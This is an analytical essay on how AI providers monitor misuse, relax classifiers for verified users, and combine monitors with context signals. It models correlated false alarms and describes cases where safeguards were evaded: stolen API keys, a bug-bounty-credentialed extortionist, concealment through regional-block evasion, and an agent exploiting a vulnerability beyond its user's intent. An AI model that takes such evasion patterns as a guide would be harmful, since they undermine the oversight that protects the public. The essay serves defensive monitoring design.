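Both companies say that approved users get fewer refusals and blocks. A classifier's block on a single request is a misuse alarm with an immediate consequence, so relaxing the classifier for approved users is a way of suppressing alarms. Neither company says that approval also cancels, lowers or postpones alarms about activity across a whole account.

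Anthropic's conditions suggest that it still wants those alarms. The October 2026 version of *Cyber Verification Program* explains that members must normally accept data retention so that Anthropic can monitor for harmful use within the programme and detect bad actors. By default, the programme also requires human review of automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, did not yet support such review, so Anthropic limited the programme there to organisations with an exemption from data retention.

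Members get fewer interruptions but can be investigated afterwards. This is a reasonable trade for the provider, because a reviewer with a long record of a member's activity can notice things that a classifier can only infer from one request, such as whether the exploit was aimed at a test machine.

Refusing fewer requests could either raise or lower the number of alarms a heavy legitimate user triggers. Some monitors in the Oxford benchmark gave refusal messages high suspicion scores, so fewer refusals might mean fewer alarms. But a model that refuses less also completes more exploit work, and the record of that work may look more suspicious than a refusal. Neither company has published figures that would show which effect is larger.

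To discount account-level alarms, a provider would have to give its monitor the user's tier and the scope of their approval. Both companies already need most of this information to decide which safeguards to apply. They may also use it internally to discount alarms, but their public descriptions do not mention this use.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic has a separate system that involves customers in reviewing alarms. It grew out of a dispute about data. Many businesses had used Anthropic's models under zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts or responses. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep this data for 30 days for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a monitor cannot connect the parts of an attack across sessions and accounts if the provider discards each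 interaction immediately.

Many companies accepted the argument but still had trouble using the models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), they objected to who did the review rather than to being reviewed. Banks, law firms and drug companies have rules about who may see certain information, and Anthropic's employees were outsiders.

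Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta on 23 November 2026, lets Anthropic's software look for misuse while the customer keeps the data and investigates the alarms:

1. The customer's prompts and responses go into its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that customers using the most capable models, Mythos and Fable, must still keep them for 30 days.
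2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. Metz describes occasional 15-minute scans by Anthropic software that the cloud service runs.
3. When the software detects a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, this lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts.
4. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. Abdullahi gives a time limit of seven calendar days.

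Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the prompts or responses. The Safety Case contains neither, so a company can add it to its existing system for collecting security alerts.

The software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. It can also flag an AI agent that goes further than its user intended, such as by exploiting a vulnerability to enter an internal database. As an example of what motivates this monitoring, Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

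The fourth step is the most interesting for false alarms, because the customer's staff may have the context that the provider lacks. Suppose the system flags a burst of exploit-related requests from a bank engineer's account on a Saturday. The bank's reviewer can check whether the red team had scheduled a test for that weekend, whether the engineer was on the team and which systems the test covered. A calendar entry made before the alarm is good evidence of authorisation.

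The same records can confirm an alarm. A stolen key may produce requests that look ordinary one at a time, but if the engineer was on a flight when they arrived, the employer has good reason to disable the key.

Anthropic says that a person reviewing a flag adds value by "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives." The customer's knowledge can therefore serve as context, but only after the monitor has raised an alarm. Neither Anthropic nor the coverage describes a way for a company to supply its test schedule in advance so that the monitor raises fewer alarms, or explains whether clearing one case makes similar alarms less likely later. Without either feature, a company with a busy red team may have to clear the same false alarm repeatedly.

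The accounts of what the reviewer can read are hard to reconcile. Abdullahi says the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing the documentation, reports that the safety records are stored in a protected form that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Companies may be expected to match the transcript IDs to their own logs. A reviewer with only an ID and a harm category could check the test calendar but could not tell whether the requests stayed within the test's scope.

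Anthropic can do little to check the customer's answer because it cannot read the transcript. A manager who clears a trusted colleague after a quick glance will therefore probably go uncorrected.

The system also does not cover all activity. Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform it covers requests through the Messages API, the main programming interface. Abdullahi lists several exclusions, including uploaded files, the results of batch jobs and sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic has not said how long the rolling window is, which makes it hard to judge whether an attacker could evade the system by spacing out the work.

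OpenAI has a counterpart called Private Safety Processing. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes it as also built around customer-controlled infrastructure. Customers must set it up before using GPT-6 Cyber in a project with zero data retention.

### Objections to verification

In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), ./techtipsy, a product engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude found a problem that needed only a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer looked up the verification programme and objected to the wait of several business days, the requirement for a passport or ID, the loss of any data-retention exemption and the chance of being rejected at the end. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed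 the problem and helped fix it.

Anthropic responded to the complaint about delay by saying that everyday secure development needs no approval and that it now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but reviews are taking longer because of high demand. A security team can apply in advance. The programme suits the blogger less well, because developers who do security work a few times a year will usually discover mid-task that they need approval, possibly when an exploit for the product is already public.

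The engineer also argues that criminals do not apply for approval, because they can use open models without safeguards. This argument is serious where an open model is good enough for the crime, because verification then burdens honest users and stops few criminals. It is weaker for crimes that require the most capable closed models.

Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the know-your-customer rules in banking, under which banks learn what is normal for a customer and look harder at risky ones. He finds it unclear whether the programme's purpose is safety or protection from lawsuits. The comparison also fits because a bank that has copied a customer's passport still does not know whether a particular transfer is honest. For an AI provider, an identity document helps hold a user accountable but does little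 else, so collecting one solely to reduce false alarms is hard to justify. Collecting one is easier to justify when the user receives a capability that others don't have.

Data retention conditions are a particular problem for people whose work is confidential. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic told API customers with zero data retention that they could open a separate workspace with retention turned on, so that only their security work is retained. Organisations with an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can use the verification programme without retention, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should let more organisations keep the data themselves. At OpenAI, zero data retention requires separate approval from Daybreak membership.

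Cloud services set their own conditions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and that its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero retention until the end of 2026.

The argument for retention is that if a provider relaxes its blocks and also deletes its records, it can neither prevent misuse nor find it later. This is convincing for exploit development, but less so for a developer checking their own product, who gets a modest relaxation in return for leaving proprietary code on someone else's servers for a month.

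Customer-controlled storage keeps a company's secrets from the provider, but it doesn't protect employees' privacy from their employer, whose security team may now investigate what they asked the model. This may be a small change for a bank, since many companies already monitor staff for insider threats. Still, an employee flagged by mistake might well prefer a reviewer who has no influence over their career.

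Independent researchers and small firms have the fewest options. Individuals cannot apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, even if they do the same work as an approved company. A one-person consultancy cannot provide two certified testers, but it may qualify for Red Team Access with a recent CVE credit in the firm's name. Daybreak isn't available in every region. A small company that is eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may have nobody to investigate a Safety Case within a week.

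Anthropic says it is selective because it must be able to confirm who an organisation is and what it does, and because someone could divert the access or compel a member to share it. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sound reasons for withholding a dangerous capability, but if a provider reused its list of approved members to discount alarms, it would reduce false alarms for established companies but not for freelance testers.

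Providers could help freelancers by checking the job instead of the business. Anthropic already accepts a client reference as part of a smaller firm's application. A client could also confirm that it hired a particular tester for particular systems and dates, which would be more useful for judging an alarm than the size of the tester's firm.

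## When the monitor and the context signal make the same mistakes

A monitor can flag a freelance penetration tester's work because it resembles an attack. If the tester cannot get approval, the provider also has no record that would explain the work, so the flag remains. Using context to suppress flags is less useful when the monitor and the context signal are often wrong about the same people.

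### What a correlation costs

Among harmless accounts, the monitor errs by raising an alarm and the context signal errs by failing to vouch. Let $a$ be the chance of the first error and $b$ the chance of the second. Let $r$, which stood for recall in earlier formulas, now be the correlation between the two errors:

$$r=\frac{P(\text{both errors})-ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}}.$$

It is zero if the errors are independent, positive if they coincide more often than independence predicts and negative if they coincide less often. A false alarm survives suppression only if both errors occur, so the false positive rate after the provider cancels vouched alarms is

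$$ab+r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of paratuberculosis in sheep, uses an equivalent formula for animals that count as infected only if two tests are both positive.

Suppose a monitor flags 2% of harmless accounts and the context signal fails to vouch for 10% of them.

| Correlation $r$ | False positive rate after suppression | Share of false alarms removed |
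|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.62% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 1.04% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 1.46% | 27% |
| 0.43 | 2.00% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.3 removes most of the gain here, though it would count as modest in many fields. At these rates, $r$ cannot exceed about 0.43, because the two errors cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. At that limit, every harmless account with an alarm is also unvouched, so suppression removes nothing. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* applies the same upper limit to pairs of medical tests.

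The same correlation leaves a larger share of false alarms in place when the monitor produces fewer of them. With $b$ still at 10%, an $r$ of 0.1 leaves 31% of the false alarms if the monitor flags 2% of harmless accounts, but 65% if it flags 0.3%, as in the main worked example. A monitor with a lower false alarm rate therefore needs a context signal whose errors are closer to independent of its own to get the same percentage reduction.

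A provider that measures $a$ and $b$ separately and multiplies them will not notice any of this. According to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, medical researchers have the same difficulty when earlier studies evaluated each test in isolation, and the simplest solution is to assume conditional independence. Because false alarms are plentiful, an AI provider can do better by collecting 300 confirmed ones and counting how many of those accounts are vouched. This gives the share of false alarms that suppression would remove, to within about six percentage points, without needing $r$.

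### Activity as a common cause

Some providers may prefer a second monitor to a context signal because it needs no paperwork from customers. They would raise an alarm only if both monitors fire. In this illustration, heavy legitimate users make up 2% of a million harmless accounts, and the two monitors' errors are independent within this group and within the remaining 98%.

| Harmless accounts | Number | First monitor fires | Second monitor fires | Both fire |
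|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy legitimate users | 20,000 | 2,000 (10%) | 10,000 (50%) | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 980 (0.1%) | 9,800 (1%) | 10 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2,980 (0.3%) | 19,800 (2%) | 1,010 |

Multiplying the two overall rates predicts 59 joint false alarms. The actual number is 1,010, about 17 times as many, although $r$ is only 0.13.

The monitors need not have copied anything from each other for this to happen. Both react to heavy use, so both tend to be wrong about the same 2% of people. If a share $h$ of harmless accounts belongs to heavy users, and the errors are independent within each group, the joint error rate differs from $ab$ by

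$$h(1-h)(a_1-a_0)(b_1-b_0),$$

where the subscript 1 marks the error rates for heavy users and 0 those for everyone else. The difference is positive whenever both systems do worse on heavy users.

The second monitor still removes two thirds of the false alarms, but it reduces the false positive rate proportionally far more for ordinary users, who were rarely flagged by mistake to begin with. Their rate falls a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%. The rate for heavy users falls only by half, from 10% to 5%, and their share of the false alarms rises from 67% to 99%.

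Heavy use can lead both monitors to flag the same harmless accounts, even when their errors on each request are independent. Suppose each monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, and the provider acts on any account that both monitors have flagged at least once. If 2% of harmless users send 5,000 requests and the rest send 50, each monitor flags about 1.3% of the accounts. Multiplying those rates predicts 163 joint false alarms per million accounts, but the actual number is about 3,100. The difference comes from the heavy users, who each have a 39% chance of being flagged by either given monitor and a 15% chance of being flagged by both.

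The provider can cut joint false alarms to one or two per million by requiring both monitors to flag the same request. However, this rule would miss an attack split across several requests if each monitor flagged a different one. It also does little for users whose subject matter causes the false alarms, because a single request about a malware payload can mislead both monitors.

### A signal that errs on other people

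A context signal's errors can also coincide with the monitor's less often than they would by chance. In the main worked example, the correlation between the two sets of errors is −0.09. The signal vouches for 90% of heavy users and 10% of other harmless users, so it fails to vouch for 88% of all harmless accounts. If the errors were independent, suppression would lower the false positive rate from 0.30% to only 0.26%. It actually lowers the rate to 0.11%, because the signal makes most of its errors on ordinary accounts, which seldom raise an alarm.

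A signal with the opposite pattern looks much better but performs worse. Suppose the provider vouches for accounts with a clean record, and this covers 90% of ordinary users but only 10% of heavy users, because most heavy users have triggered an alarm before.

| Context signal | Harmless accounts vouched | Rate if errors were independent | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vouches for heavy users | 12% | 0.26% | 0.11% |
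| Mostly vouches for everyone else | 88% | 0.03% | 0.19% |

The clean record correctly identifies seven times as many harmless customers as the other signal, but it removes 36% of the false alarms, compared with 64% for the other.

Negative correlations are very unlikely between two tests that use similar procedures, according to *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for animal disease, because similar methods tend to agree more often on the wrong answer. A second language model that reads the same transcript is therefore a poor choice of context signal, and an employer's record of authorised work is a better one.

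Even a good signal may make mistakes about the same heavy users as the monitor. In the worked example, 2,000 of the 20,000 heavy users are unvouched, and the monitor flags 10% of them, the same share as for other heavy users. If these 2,000 were instead mostly freelancers with unusual projects, and the monitor flagged 30% of them while the average for heavy users stayed at 10%, surviving false alarms would rise from 1,082 to 1,482. The overall rate would still be low, at 0.15%, but these freelancers would each have a 30% risk of a false alarm, both before and after suppression.

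### Shared errors among misusers

In misuse cases, the monitor errs by raising no alarm, and the context signal errs by marking the user as legitimate. Suppose the monitor catches 80 of 100 misusers and the signal wrongly marks 20 of the same 100 as legitimate. Recall after suppression depends on how many of those 20 are among the 80 the monitor caught.

| Misusers the signal vouches for | Recall after suppression |
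|---|---|
| The 20 the monitor misses | 80% |
| 20 at random | 64% |
| 20 of the 80 the monitor catches | 60% |

In the first row, the two systems make exactly the same mistakes, so suppression loses no detections, because the monitor never flagged the misusers that the context signal wrongly vouched for. In the last row, their mistakes never coincide, so the provider would otherwise have caught every misuser the signal wrongly vouched for. A positive correlation between errors therefore raises the false positive rate among harmless accounts but protects recall among misusers. In the sheep study's formulas, a positive covariance likewise lowers the specificity of two tests that must both be positive and raises their sensitivity.

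Protecting recall has limited value, since the provider still misses the 20 cases it missed before. This protection also doesn't extend to other ways of combining signals. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of misusers and either can raise an alarm alone. Together they miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same people. A provider that adds a second monitor to catch more misuse therefore needs the misses to differ. If it uses a context signal to cancel alarms instead, it should worry more about misusers whom the monitor flags but the context signal clears.

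In the main worked example, the context signal marks only 5% of misusers as legitimate, so recall after suppression is between 75% and 80% however strongly the signal's errors correlate with the monitor's. The correlation matters more if the signal often marks misusers as legitimate.

### Shared errors in language models

No published study appears to have measured the correlation between a misuse monitor's errors and those of an outside record. Researchers have compared language models with one another, but that is more like comparing two monitors.

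*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

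These percentages cannot be used as $r$ in the formula, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong and don't measure how often that happens. The measure would be useless for a yes-or-no alarm, because two monitors that are both wrong always give the same answer. Still, the result makes it plausible that two capable monitors would find the same harmless work suspicious.

A smaller test by Kim and colleagues is closer to monitoring because it uses ratings. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the pairs themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between each model's rating and the human rating had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusually high or low one shifts both models' gaps in the same direction.

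The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked at random. Some of the applicants who got none were presumably a poor fit for the job, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a legitimate heavy user who loses access at one AI provider could run into the same mistake at the next, for much the same reason.

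### The effective number of judges

Other studies measure the correlation between errors directly. They test "judges", language models that assess a piece of text, and express the result as an effective number of independent judges. The average error of $n$ independent judges varies less as $n$ grows. If their errors have an average correlation $\bar r$, the average is only as steady as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar r}$$

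independent judges. However many judges join the panel, this number cannot exceed $1/\bar r$.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors.

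Kohli used disagreement among 100 human annotators to measure how hard each pair was, and found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer sorting. The judges also shared a bias toward finding contradictions. When all nine were wrong, about half of the errors were false findings of contradiction, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct answers. Monitors that share a tendency to see attacks in harmless work would fail in a similar way.

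Some of the errors Kohli counts may be defensible, because the correct answer is whatever most annotators chose, and on some pairs they were nearly evenly split. Even so, the judges on the panel do not independently confirm one another's answers. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but they would have been right 99.99% of the time if their errors were independent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used a different task, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two kinds of prompt each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges.

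Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93% of the time on the same kind of question. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. At those rates, a second judge repeats roughly 60% of the first one's mistakes. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60 and accuracy was only 71%, so a second judge would repeat about 70% of the first one's mistakes.

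Using a second monitor from a different company would probably not help much. Across the six leading models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs from the same one. Pairing a leading model with a small open one gave 0.07. But models with a low correlation can still share more mistakes if they are less accurate. By the formula, two of the small models would both be wrong on about 16% of the questions, compared with about 5% for two of the three leading models, despite the leading models' much higher correlation.

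The effective number of independent monitors is a poor guide to rare false alarms. The two monitors in the heavy-user illustration have a correlation of 0.13, which makes them worth about 1.8 independent monitors out of a possible 2. A provider could easily accept that figure, even though joint false alarms are 17 times as common as they would be if the monitors were independent. For rare errors, measuring the joint rate directly is much safer.

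An average over all judges and cases can also hide a group that fails together. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on selected pairs so that judges with the same weakness were wrong at the same time. Reversing the answers on 20% of the pairs lowered the correlation among the judges' votes from 0.22 to 0.07 and raised the effective number from 3.4 to 6.0. The panel seemed more independent while its majority decisions became less reliable. The experiment was artificial, but a low average correlation across all of a provider's customers could hide a high one among malware analysts.

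### Why adding monitors stops helping

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, offer a mathematical account of shared errors. In its simplest form, each model $j$ has a hidden score for each question,

$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j,$$

and errs if the score falls below a threshold. The factor $U$ is the same for all models and represents whatever makes the question misleading. The term $\xi_j$ belongs to one model alone. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two models' hidden scores.

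Adding models averages out the individual terms but leaves $U$ untouched. If every model has an error rate $\epsilon$ below one half, then even an unlimited number of them, combined in the best possible way, will be wrong with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the probability that $U$ is bad enough to mislead more than half of the models. With an error rate of 25% and a $\rho$ of 0.55, the floor is about 18%. If the errors were independent, it would be zero.

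The value of 0.55 is the average that Turkmen and colleagues estimated for 12 models on yes-or-no questions from a medical exam. Their fitted model also reproduced how often several models were wrong at once. On film reviews, where the task was to tell whether the reviewer liked the film, the average was 0.90. Choosing models partly for their differences helped a little. On the medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for models chosen by accuracy alone.

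These values of $\rho$ measure something different from the correlations of 0.21 and 0.39 in the studies of judges, so the higher values can't be compared with them directly. For two models that are each wrong 25% of the time, a hidden correlation of 0.55 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.35. If each were wrong only 1% of the time, the same hidden correlation would give an $r$ of about 0.15, but the second model would still repeat about 16% of the first one's errors, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

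For misuse monitors, $U$ could be how much a harmless account looks like an attacker's. The exact floor would not apply, because the theory assumes that the answer to half of the questions is yes, and misuse is rare. The general mechanism still applies, so if a feature of the account misleads every monitor that reads the same activity, a provider cannot correct the error by having the monitors vote.

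### Attack investigations, where few errors overlapped

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, report results that seem to show the opposite. They gave five language models computer logs from 51 scenarios, some harmless and some with attacks. The models had to decide whether an alert was real or find particular kinds of attacker activity. Of the distinct false positives, 350 occurred in only one or two models and 19 in four or more. Anand and colleagues suggest that combining different models may lower false positive rates.

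Four or more models made the same error in only 19 cases, mainly because three of the models made few errors. Fourteen of these cases came from one public dataset, in which the models judged alerts on 145 harmless log excerpts. Two Gemini models each flagged about 80% of the excerpts, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 17%, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each flagged 8%. If the errors had been independent, this dataset would have produced about three such cases instead of 14.

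Fourteen is also more than half of the possible maximum, which was 24. Four models can flag the same piece only if at least two of the three stricter ones flag it, and those three raised only 48 false alarms in total.

Voting among the five models would have gained little in this part of the test. Each model caught all five attacks, and a rule requiring four votes would have left 14 false alarms, two more than GPT-5 raised alone. Kohli's panel also did no better than its best model.

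In the other tasks, the models had to pick out individual events from around 60,000 lines of log in the same dataset. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few ways to be wrong, but here two models could both be wrong and still name different lines, so overlap was bound to be rare. Even so, four or more models agreed on four false findings of persistence, meaning a foothold that lets an attacker keep access to a computer. No model made more than 34 such errors on these logs, so independent errors would practically never coincide like that.

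Flagging an account is more like the alert task than the search for single lines, because the monitor only has to decide whether something is wrong. A provider can therefore expect two language-model monitors to share many more false alarms than they would by chance, though how many more depends on the models and on how many errors the better one makes.

Changing the form of the evidence appeared to reduce shared errors more than changing the model did. Some scenarios came both as raw logs and in a compact version that listed which program did what to which file. Of the 75 false positives on these scenarios, the models made only one in both versions. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the two versions divided the logs into pieces of different sizes, which may have made matching errors harder to find.

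Anand and colleagues read the models' reasoning for the 19 widely shared mistakes. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks, such as a task called "clear_logs". In 17, they cited the order of events, and sometimes a large amount of activity in a short time. Alarming vocabulary and high volume also get heavy legitimate users flagged.

Four of the 19 involved activity that the researchers thought would be hard to label with certainty without outside context, such as someone turning off a system's integrity checks. An administrator's record of planned maintenance might have resolved the uncertainty. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) compared rules in a test on payment approvals. A rule that counted distinct sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes was equally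 safe but blocked 7.4%.

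## Misusers who are vouched for, and how to test for them

When the monitor and the context signal are wrong about the same harmless people, the false alarms stay in the queue, where the provider can see them. Suppression can also fail when the two sets of errors are uncorrelated. If many misusers are vouched for, the provider cancels the alarms that correctly flagged them.

In the main worked example, 5% of misusers are vouched. The table shows what happens if that share rises and nothing else changes.

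| Misusers vouched | True alarms left | False alarms left | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76 | 1,082 | 76% | 6.6% |
| 25% | 60 | 1,082 | 60% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 40 | 1,082 | 40% | 3.6% |

The false alarms stay at 1,082 because no harmless user's status has changed, so a dashboard that counts only false alarms would show nothing wrong. Total alarms fall by only 3% from the first row to the last. Reviewers would confirm 40 cases instead of 76, but a manager could easily mistake that for a decline in misuse.

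Vouched status divides the odds of misuse by about 13 if 5% of misusers are vouched for, but by only 1.3 if 50% are. If a missed case is as bad as 100 false alarms, cancelling alarms for vouched users does more harm than good once about 24% of misusers are vouched for. If a missed case is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the limit is 2.4%.

### How misusers come to be vouched

Some misusers are insiders whose employer truthfully confirms who they are. Others take over an account that someone has vouched for, or earn a genuine credential and use it for a purpose it doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes examples of people whose context signals could have misled a provider.

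In one case, criminals stole AI API keys from companies they had broken into and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic does not say that the key's owner had any special approval. If the owner had, the criminals' requests would have received the same lenient treatment as the owner's.

Another attacker was a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The attacker claimed that two of the companies they had broken into and extorted had paid them $2,000 and $5,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies give for reports of security flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that individual researchers may qualify for Anthropic's lowest tier of approval if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Such a record is good evidence of skill,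 but this attacker also had one if the claim is true.

Even work that an employer's records show as authorised can be misuse. Anthropic describes a user, probably an independent consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service, who used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. According to Anthropic, the user designed the system to get around laws that require a court order for some of the records. The client would presumably have confirmed that it wanted the work, because it stood to gain from the misuse.

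Suppression can itself raise the share of misusers who are vouched, because an account that receives fewer alarms is more valuable to steal.

### Scientists whose context counted against them

Anthropic's report also describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It calls these people working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

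| Research | Affiliation | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to enhance the chikungunya virus | Apparently civilian researchers, but a military institute | A platform that evaded regional blocks and hid content |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | A credible institution outside the US | Hidden location and an anonymous email address |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade immunity | A state-associated disease laboratory | A reseller with more than a dozen customers |
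| Atlas of venom peptides and design of new ones | A state-supported programme | Evasion of regional blocks |
| Computational redesign of toxins | A national research programme | Evasion of regional blocks and deliberately vague progress reports |

In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's classifier had blocked every exchange linked to the requests. Anthropic still investigated because it found the research more worrying in combination with the military institute. The context made Anthropic more suspicious about an alert it could otherwise have closed.

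The investigations still did not establish intent, because every project had a plausible beneficial use. The bird flu work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early. The orthopoxvirus project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The venom project's stated goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines.

Scientists may also be wrong about what their own work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A provider could therefore be wrong to rely on a scientist's statement of purpose even when it is honest.

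The evidence against the five users varies in strength. State affiliation alone is weak evidence of a harmful purpose. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Hiding one's location is also weak evidence, since anyone in an unsupported region has to do it to use Claude. Asking for vague descriptions in progress reports is more suspicious, though scientists sometimes have innocent reasons to keep unpublished work confidential.

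Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, so the bans do not show that it had confirmed biological misuse. Outsiders cannot check its judgement because it withheld the names, institutions, countries and specific biological agents. Anthropic says that identifying the scientists could expose them to harm, and the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* also attributes the decision to withhold these details partly to uncertainty about the scientists' aims. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI* mentions that the findings met some scepticism.

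The cases matter for suppression even if all five scientists were innocent. They had real jobs and research programmes, so a signal based on professional standing might have counted in favour of several of them. Professional standing explains why a virologist asks about viruses, but the provider needs other evidence that the purpose is harmless.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which use account and institutional signals to check legitimacy. This is a sensible way to decide who gets access, provided monitoring continues afterwards. The same cases are a reason not to let an institution's name cancel an alarm.

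### Limiting what a vouched account can do

A provider can make vouched misusers less dangerous by restricting the discount, but each restriction brings back some false alarms or makes more work for honest users.

The most natural restriction is to discount only alarms about the authorised task. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) similarly limits the lighter safeguards to the uses the customer described in the application. This restriction leaves more false alarms for people whose work changes often. If a fifth of the heavy users' vouched false alarms in the example fell outside the recorded task, 360 would return, raising the total from 1,082 to 1,442.

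Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 show how much the scope of approval can matter. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran the model five times on each of 10 challenges that require planning and carrying out a multistage cyber operation.

| Approval | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Someone who took over a Defense Access account would have had little success with these operations, while someone with a Red Team account would not have been blocked at all. A provider should therefore review activity on Red Team accounts, the higher tier, more closely after the fact. The results do not show how well the safeguards treat honest defenders, because they cover only simulated operations, not ordinary defensive work.

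An expiry date limits the damage from an outdated record or a stolen account. Anthropic limited Defense Access members' API keys to seven days and gave members until 15 December 2026 to stop using such keys altogether. If the key in the ShinyHunters case had lasted only seven days, the thief would have lost access at least two weeks earlier, unless they could also steal its replacement. However, busy people forget to renew. If 10% of the vouched heavy users let their approval lapse, about 180 false alarms would return.

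Setting a maximum on the total discount for context signals keeps the strongest alarms in the queue whatever the account's status. In the earlier example with high and low scores, subtracting 1.1 from the log-odds left high-scoring vouched alarms just above the cutoff. Subtracting 1.1 for each of two signals would remove those alarms too, unless the provider set the maximum at 1.1. If half of all misusers are vouched, recall is 60% with this maximum and 40% if the provider cancels every vouched alarm. The maximum also leaves 190 more false alarms, which fall on honest people whose work looks most like an attack.

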